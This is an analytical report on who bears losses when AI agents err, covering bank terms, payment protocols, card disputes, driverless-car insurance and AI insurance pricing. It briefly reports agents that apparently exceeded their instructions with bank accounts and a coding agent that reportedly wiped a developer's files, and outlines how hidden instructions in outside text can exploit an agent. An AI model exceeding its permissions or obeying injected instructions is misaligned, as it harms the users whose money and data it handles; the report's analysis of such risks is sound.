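On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said that the bank would not give outside agents open access to customers' accounts (Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents with access to accounts appeared to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this.

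A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was also blocking purchases by agents whose users had given them a card number. Agents were already shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The payment company Stripe gets agents' purchases through by using one-time virtual cards, but merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

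Wells Fargo allows AI agents but puts the risk on customers, under new terms that took effect on 24 November and cover roughly 70 million digital banking customers. An agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Citibank went further that month and made customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent (송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). Several of these banks are building their own AI assistants (Colliander (2026), *Bankerna*), so they also have a commercial reason to make outside agents less attractive.

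Citibank's clause probably would not hold up for a bank account. Customers can't sign away the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and a thief who steals a login from an agent is arguably not someone the customer authorized. The Wells Fargo clause is more likely to hold up when the agent itself makes the mistake, because Regulation E already tends to support that result.

A bank can keep its losses low by blocking agents or by disclaiming responsibility for them. But when a bank writes "without further verification" into a contract, it is stating that nobody will check the agent's transactions, and the customer lacks the remedy that was supposed to make this tolerable.

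### What a record of consent can prove

Payment companies are building records of what a shopper asked for. Most of these records rely on digital signatures. The shopper's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the text of her instruction. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code came from the secret key and that the text has not changed since. If somebody altered "under $150" to "under $190", the check would fail.

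Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two documents. One records the purchase details and the buyer's consent, and the other approves a specific amount. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard and Google developed together, links the buyer's identity, original instructions and the outcome in one record, according to AlgeriaTech. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a way for shops to tell approved agents from other bots.

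Other tools limit what the agent can do. A token under the protocol from Stripe and OpenAI works at only one shop and for only one total. In an example from Visa's *Security and Trust*, a customer wants a pair of shoes for no more than $100, and Visa's network checks the purchase against her limit in real time. These limits prevent some errors, but they work best on things that software can compare, such as a price or a shop's name.

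A signed record is valuable to the shop because an agent's purchase lacks most of the evidence that shops normally use in disputes. The internet address belongs to the AI company's data centre, and no browsing history shows that a person chose the goods. Authentication at checkout also tends to fail, because the bank's software detects no typing or screen movement, flags the purchase as suspicious and sends a one-time code that the agent can't receive. The shop then loses the sale or, if it goes ahead without authentication, bears the loss from any fraud.

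The record helps the shopper less. In the grocery case, it would prove that she asked for groceries under $150 and that the agent bought a $60 cheese, which nobody disputes. If she had said "no dairy", the record would prove that the agent made an error, but she would still need a rule that makes somebody pay for it. TinyFish also notes that the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no reason code for agents and no field for the instructions they received. In September, EMVCo, the card networks' technical body, published a draft standard that would store what the customer approved but does not cover disputes or liability.

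### How often a person still approves

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires the user to approve every purchase. The user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026)). If the shop, the items, the price or the delivery details change, the user must approve again. The first release is available only to US subscribers on the Pro plan (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)).

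Under OpenAI's terms, the company is not the seller and does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. Asking the shopper to approve a purchase therefore gives her a chance to notice a mistake in the order, but it also weakens any later complaint if she approves without reading.

Meta's shopping agent also leaves the final approval to the user. Mastercard's virtual card for agents, released in September, makes this approval optional and lets the cardholder set a spending cap or restrict the agent to certain shops. OpenAI expects its users to eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026)).

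The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would have users choose whether to confirm every contract an AI agent makes for them, only some (those above a set price, for example) or none. They would choose when they first use the agent. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text.

ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned a survey of US and UK consumers who buy fashion items. Only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them.

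Under the review rule, they seem to be right about groceries, but only narrowly. Suppose looking over the basket takes 15 seconds, which costs 25 cents at $60 an hour. One basket in 50 contains a $60 mistake, and the shopper catches four in five of them. If she can't recover any money, looking saves her 96 cents on average. If she can return the goods and recover 90% of the price for $10 of effort, looking saves 26 cents, barely more than it costs. A good return process would make approval nearly pointless for a purchase of this size, as the repair explanation predicts. For a $10 mistake, looking saves only 16 cents even if she can't get a refund, so it isn't worth her time.

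### Payments in stablecoins

Some agents pay in stablecoins instead of by card. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created a protocol for this called x402, named after a long-unused web code that means "Payment Required". When an agent asks a website for a data file, for example, the site replies with the code and a request for payment. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer, and the site receives the money and sends the file, with no person involved.

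A stablecoin payment settles at once, and neither side has a right to reverse it. FBT Gibbons points out that these payments lack card authentication, chargebacks and Regulation E's protection against unauthorized transfers. An issuer can freeze stolen tokens, but usually only at the request of a court or the police, which doesn't help someone whose agent bought the wrong file. The firm calls stablecoins a realistic near-term route for some agent purchases, but this is a forecast, not a measure of current use.

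Refunds depend on the seller. AgentPaywall's *Payments and Refunds*, the terms of a small service that charges agents for access to websites, allows refunds at the company's discretion in limited cases, such as a duplicate payment. The company says it can't recover money sent to a wrong address. An agent that pays too little or uses an unsupported network may lose what it sent. An escrow such as Circle's Refund Protocol would offer more protection, but it makes little sense to hold a payment for two days when the file costs a cent.

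The lack of a remedy hardly matters for one such payment, since paying a person to glance at it would cost 25 times as much as the file. Repetition is the bigger danger. An agent stuck in a loop that buys a one-cent file ten times a second would spend $2,880 in eight hours. Nobody would review those payments or be able to dispute them, so the best safeguard is to keep little money in the agent's wallet.

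### Whether card disputes can absorb the errors

In July, Visa (2026) announced card purchases by AI agents on participating merchants' websites in Europe, after earlier tests in controlled shops. No public source gives a dispute rate for these purchases, so predictions about disputes rely on reasoning rather than data.

TinyFish is confident that payments "will solve this", mainly because the card system already makes someone pay at each stage of a dispute. Merchants typically pay a fee of $15 to $20 per dispute, and those with too many disputes can lose the right to take cards. These costs push merchants to prevent errors, and there is no comparable pressure for coding and customer-service agents. American Express also expects disputes to fall, because it will be able to see what each customer asked for.

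Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting disputes, expects disputes to increase. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, customers dispute 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders and 6% of the orders placed by AI agents. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 1.68%, above the 1.5% at which Visa may begin to penalise a merchant with enough cases. Visa counts disputes over agents' purchases like any others. Goodwin adds that shoppers who merely regret a purchase will be tempted to claim that they didn't receive what was agreed.

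Visa cardholders now dispute about four payments in 10,000. If agents made a tenth of Visa payments and customers disputed 1% of those, total disputes would rise to about 3.4 times their present number, or some 360 million a year. Today's staff could not handle that many, but software already does part of the work and could process most claims automatically. Mastercard forecasts a smaller increase, with chargeback costs worldwide growing from $36.9 billion in 2026 to $46.1 billion in 2029, about 8% a year.

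So the system can probably handle the number of disputes, but it is less likely to lead to better agents. Merchants pay the fees and penalties, but they can't change how an agent interprets a request. Visa's rule and the banks' new terms also give issuers grounds to refuse a customer's dispute. The British banks Anderson describes grew careless about cash machines when customers paid for the errors, and an AI company that pays for none of its agent's mistakes has a similar incentive. Large retailers can shift some of the cost to the AI company by contract, but Goodwin expects small ones to lack the bargaining power.

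## Insurance where harm cannot be undone: driverless cars and AI agents

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, even though money can't undo a permanent injury or a death. So people sometimes give up human review where errors can't be undone. A company that runs driverless taxis normally pays when one of them injures somebody, because it operates both the car and the software, whereas an AI company usually pays nothing when its shopping agent buys the wrong item.

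A driver watches the road and can overrule the software before a mistake hurts anyone. Although she doesn't approve each turn in advance, this is close enough to human review for the comparison to work.

### Who pays after a crash

In the United States, state law determines who pays, and an injured person generally has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Proving a software defect can be expensive.

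Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* removes this step. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist whose injuries would normally entitle her to £80,000, but she was a quarter to blame because she had no lights. The car's insurer owes her £60,000. She has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, but she doesn't have to show what was wrong with the software. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the software's maker. If it recovers more than it paid her, it must give her the difference. As in a card dispute, the customer or victim gets her money first and the companies argue afterwards.

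The rule also protects people inside the car, and insurers can't contract out of it except in a few cases. A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if she altered the software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update that she should have known was critical for safety. If the car injures a stranger in either case, the insurer must still pay the stranger but can recover the money from her as far as the policy allows.

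British insurers have had this duty since 2021, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. But it applies only to vehicles on an official list, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had not published one by February 2026. The duty therefore covered no cars for about five years.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for keeping an authorised vehicle safe. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car behaves while the software is driving. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator must handle maintenance and breakdowns. Regulators will be able to fine these companies or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. Most of these rules should take effect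 in the second half of 2027.

Germany changed less. It already had strict liability for car accidents, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness. According to Allianz's *Liability and Safety*, Germany kept that system when it passed laws on automated cars in 2017 and 2021, and changed only the limits on how much victims can recover.

### Waymo's claims and crashes

The best evidence on what driverless cars cost insurers comes from Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). They counted liability claims, in which somebody else seeks money from the car's side after an accident. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

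The comparison group was human drivers insured in the same areas, which matters because crash rates vary by neighbourhood. At the human rate, Waymo would have had roughly 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. A second comparison used only newer cars with driver assistance such as automatic braking. Waymo (2024) published the results in December 2024. Its newest figures, posted on 24 September 2026, count crashes instead of claims.

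| Measure | Driverless miles | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 92% |
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | Newer cars | 86% |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | Newer cars | 90% |
| Crashes causing any injury | 270 million | Human drivers in the same cities | 82% |
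| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 270 million | Human drivers in the same cities | 95% |

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, even if 25 was the right number to expect. The crash data are less affected by chance because they cover more than ten times the distance. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which implies that they were in about 185. The crash figures include crashes regardless of fault, so other drivers caused some of those 185.

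Waymo produced or helped to produce all of these figures, though the research has passed peer review. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare well, because American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles and so would have only about three in 270 million. In November 2026 Waymo temporarily took its cars off motorways across the United States after a series of incidents (Auto Express, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, 2026).

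### What let the driver leave

Insurance was available in America from the start. A 2012 California law required companies testing driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages. But car insurance is far older than driverless cars, so it can't explain when companies removed the driver. Good insurance rules aren't enough either. Britain decided in 2018 who would pay for damage, but London's first robotaxi service, which the British company Wayve runs through Uber, still had a person in the driving seat in September 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

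Permits had a more direct effect. Permit rules that came into force on 15 May 2026 gave British companies a new route to a fully driverless service, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). To use it, a company needs approval for the vehicle, a place on the official list and, if it carries passengers, a permit (Burges Salmon). Wayve's service didn't use that route.

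In October 2023, a human-driven car in California knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Although Cruise could pay for the injury, state regulators suspended its driverless permits that month, partly because they said the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

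Published safety evidence came too late to explain why the first driverless services were allowed to open. Waymo began driverless rides for the public in Phoenix about three years before Swiss Re's first study, which covered only 3.8 million miles. At launch, Waymo's evidence came from its own tests, most of them with a person at the wheel. The later data probably help explain why Waymo could expand while Cruise could not. Under Britain's draft safety standard, authorised cars would have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, so companies there would need safety evidence before their cars were authorised.

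Companies wanted to remove the driver to save money. A driver who earns $25 an hour in a car averaging 15 miles an hour costs $1.67 per mile. If an injury claim costs $100,000 and a property claim $5,000, Waymo's 11 claims come to about one cent per mile, and claims at the human rate would come to about 11 cents. A company that treated claims as the only cost of crashes would therefore remove the driver even if its software were no safer than a person and a driver could have prevented every crash.

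Under the review rule, p is so low per mile that review costs more than it saves, even though the recovery rate r for a death is zero. But the amount an insurer pays for a death doesn't measure what the victim lost, so the company's calculation leaves out much of the harm. This is a good reason for a regulator to decide when companies can remove the driver.

### Why even Waymo is hard to price

An insurer sets a price by combining a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. Actuaries call the weight on the customer's own record its credibility. The standard formula for credibility is Z = w/(w + K), where w is the amount of driving observed and K is larger when the record is noisy or when customers differ little. If K is 30 million miles, a city's record of 10 million miles gets a weight of 0.25. An insurer that sees 4 crashes per million miles there and 6 elsewhere would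 predict 5.5 per million miles for that city.

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles. The weights for whole cities ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even the most informative city record contributed less than half of that city's estimate.

One reason is that the formula assumes the risk stays roughly the same over time. That is nearly true of human drivers, who change slowly as a group. But every software release can change how all of Waymo's cars drive at once, and any one version has still driven few miles in any one city. Jang's method lets an insurer borrow evidence from cities with similar streets, but Jang estimates that it would take about 12 cities to show that this works better than simpler methods.

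AI agents are even harder to insure than driverless cars. They do many kinds of work for many kinds of customer, nobody publishes a measure of their use comparable to miles driven, and a developer can replace the underlying model several times a year.

### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

Most American businesses buy general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures somebody, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation in an advertisement. Many insurers use standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, they have been able to add any of three ISO exclusions for generative AI, which produces text or images. The first excludes all these harms if they arise from generative AI. The second excludes only defamation and similar wrongs, and the third excludes only injury or damage from a company's products or finished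 work.

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish contains no nuts, and she ends up in hospital. If the restaurant's policy includes the first exclusion, the restaurant might have to compensate her itself.

Nobody has published how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, didn't know in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, and she expected the exclusions to spread quickly. She also saw a reason for insurers to hold back, since almost every business uses AI and a policy that excludes it is less attractive. Some may charge more for the risk instead.

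These exclusions matter less for a coding agent that deletes a database, because general liability policies usually don't cover lost data anyway. A company would look to its cyber insurance or its professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in the services it sells. Insurers are narrowing some of this coverage too. W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and similar policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, judged that it excludes 39 of the 55 kinds of AI risk they listed.

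Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for now, but warns that insurers can remove AI from these policies too, through small changes to definitions. A customer may not notice until it makes a claim. Several policies may also each exclude a different part of the same accident, so that none pays for it.

If insurance were what made unsupervised agents acceptable, companies should have become more cautious as insurers withdrew. There is little sign that they did. Card networks, for example, were opening shops to agents in the same months. But this is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much cover insurers have withdrawn, and some companies probably haven't noticed the change.

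### What specialist policies offer

A few companies now sell insurance written for AI. Some of them, including Armilla, design and sell the policies while established insurers bear the risk.

| Seller | What it offers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Liability cover for model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | Liability cover for agents, including false statements and data leaks | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
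| Munich Re | Backing for a performance guarantee that an AI company gives its customers | A limit for each guarantee, and a price that rises with use |
| Testudo | Liability cover for mid-sized companies | On sale since January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Liability cover for small businesses | On sale since March 2026 |

It isn't clear from the public record whether these policies have paid for an agent's mistake. According to Leung and colleagues, no seller publishes its claims record. Armilla and AIUC had been insuring AI for less than two years, and Munich Re, which started in 2018, doesn't report losses for this product separately.

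The advertised cover is also a poor guide to what a policy would pay. Leung and colleagues compared the 55 risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers advertised cover in 53% of these, excluded the risk in 20% and left it unclear in 28%. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on marketing material and call the 53% an upper bound. A companion paper compared the same risks with 3,054 reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered fraud with fake audio or video, the most frequent recent problem.

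### When every agent fails together

Pooling works when errors are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a given year. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the errors are independent, the actual total will usually be within about $1 million of that.

Suppose instead that all 10,000 agents run on one model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every agent cause its loss. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but losses are zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

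The second insurer has to charge far more. This example assumes that each insurer must hold enough money to pay claims in a very bad year, and that investors want an extra 5% a year for tying that money up. With independent errors, $4 million beyond the expected loss covers almost any year and adds $20 per agent. With the shared fault, the insurer needs $990 million beyond the expected loss, which adds $4,950 per agent. Before administrative costs, the premiums are $1,020 and $5,950, even though each customer's risk is the same.

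Signing up more customers doesn't help. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that as the pool grows, the variance of the average loss per agent approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here q is the chance of a shared failure in a year, S is the average loss per agent when one happens, and I is the average loss per agent in an ordinary year. With q at 1%, S at $100,000 and I at $1,000, the average loss per agent varies by about $9,850 in either direction, whether the pool contains ten thousand agents or ten million. Without shared failures, it would vary by about $100 for ten thousand agents and $3 for ten million.

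Limits on each policy only partly protect insurers. If 100 customers each hold $25 million of cover and the same model fails them all, the insurers could owe $2.5 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't easily price one mistake by an AI provider that hits many. Mutual cover for smart contracts has the same weakness.

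Driverless cars share software too. Allianz's *Autonomous mobility in the US, China, and Europe* mentions reports that an update in Wuhan stopped robotaxis across the city. But a shared fault is less dangerous if its effects appear gradually. A car with faulty software usually crashes only when it encounters the situation that triggers the fault, so the operator may see the first few accidents and withdraw the fleet, as Waymo did on motorways. AI agents can act much faster. The coding agent that reportedly wiped a developer's files took less than two minutes, and an update that caused the same error everywhere could do most of its damage before the provider noticed.

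Insurers have dealt with disasters that hit many customers at once, such as hurricanes and terrorism. Leung and colleagues compare ways to handle similar losses from AI. Businesses can use models from more than one provider, or form a company that insures its own members. Insurers can share large losses in a pool, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A government can promise to cover losses above some level, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002.

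The first of these is already possible and the others are harder. A hurricane bond can pay out at a certain wind speed, but nobody has agreed on a comparable measure for a failing model. A provider's decision to withdraw a model would be an unreliable measure, because the provider might withdraw one that had caused customers no losses or keep running one that had caused large losses. No disaster has yet pushed a government to step in.

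### Pricing each task from its log

Xu and colleagues propose pricing the ordinary, unshared losses with a method they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of everything an agent did during a task. The same agent is nearly harmless when it reads documents for an analyst and dangerous when it moves money for a bank, so they price each combination of customer, task and trace rather than charging all users of a model the same price.

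First, a program sorts the actions in the log into types such as read, write, delete and pay. It then scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero overall, whatever its other scores. The method combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions to estimate the chance of a loss, and uses the customer's assets to estimate its size. Every step follows fixed rules rather than an AI model's judgement, so that a customer can check it.

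The expected claim is then

p × v × (1 − ρ) × (the loss above the deductible, up to the policy's limit)

where p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the agent caused it, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. For example, take a 2% chance of a $60,000 loss, with v at 0.9, ρ at 10%, a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit. The insurer's share of the loss would be $40,000 before the other reductions, and the expected claim is $648. The premium adds a charge for rare large losses.

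On 25,000 simulated tasks, a single price per product differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average. Pricing from the trace cut that error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for those who remained.

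The result is partly circular. The simulation sets "true" losses using the same kinds of information about customers and logs that the trace method uses to set prices, so the trace method was bound to do well. The comparison shows how far off a single price could be if losses behave as Xu and colleagues assume, but it isn't evidence that they do.

A second test used the logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, though the losses were still estimates. Better pricing alone didn't reduce losses, since a premium only moves them to the insurer. Losses fell once the method also sent a task to review when the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of review. That cut the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%, to $3,100. It reviewed 18.8% of tasks, whereas a panel of AI judges needed to review 51.3% to do as well.

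The score that triggers review is only a modest predictor of failure. Given a failed and a successful coding task, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the logs reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred the simple score because an insurer can explain it to a customer.

Insurers cannot yet test any of this against what they have paid, because they have no history of closed claims (cases they have investigated and settled) for AI agents. The specialist policies are too new, and ordinary policies weren't written to record whether an agent was involved. Xu and colleagues instead based the size of losses on 31 public cases. A human expert accepted 295 of 300 of the method's labels, which supports the way the rules classify losses but not the dollar amounts.

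Some agents may never produce a history that insurers can use. The number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features in the log that might matter. An agent that only reviews contracts, with fixed permissions, has few such features and many comparable logs. A general assistant that can do anything has many such features and few comparable logs, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it isn't insurable in this way.

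### Whether insurers would make agents safer

The hopeful view is that insurers will do some of a regulator's work. They lose money when customers have accidents, so they have a reason to inspect, demand precautions and charge careless customers more. HSB, which now sells AI cover to small businesses, began as the Hartford Steam Boiler company in 1866 and made its name by inspecting the boilers it insured. AIUC's audit is a modern version of those inspections. Insurers could also require the kind of selective review that Xu and colleagues tested as a condition of cover.

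But an insurer counts only what it would have to pay. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, a $500 review would prevent it, and the policy's limit is $40,000. The review would save the insurer $400 on average, which is less than the review costs, so the insurer wouldn't ask for one, even though the review would prevent an average of $10,000 in total losses. In the review rule, the insurer's b is 0.04. Higher limits would raise b, but insurers keep limits low because they don't know the risk.

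Inspection also works better on boilers than on agents. An inspector can see corrosion, and one boiler's explosion doesn't make others explode. An audit of an agent may be out of date after the next model update, but an inspector can still usefully check what the agent is able to do. If it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, an attacker can exploit it by hiding instructions in the text. Removing any one of the three abilities closes that route. An insurer could refuse cover until the customer removes one. Leung and colleagues found no product whose public terms appeared to set a price on this.

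So far, insurers seem to exclude AI from their policies more often than they inspect it, because an exclusion needs only a paragraph in a standard form and nobody has the data to price the risk. Those that do cover AI could also misprice it. An insurer that has seen only independent errors could charge far too little for years before a shared fault revealed the mistake. Customers who had given up their own checks because they were insured would then find that the insurer couldn't pay.

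Car insurers are better placed to act as a check than insurers of AI agents because nearly every driver must have insurance, claims are plentiful and a regulator can take a dangerous fleet off the road. No comparable law requires the owner of an AI agent to insure it. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond to the shared risk first with tighter limits, or with exclusions for the failure of a major AI provider, and expect a public guarantee only much later. If they are right, the customers of a failed model would bear most of that loss themselves.
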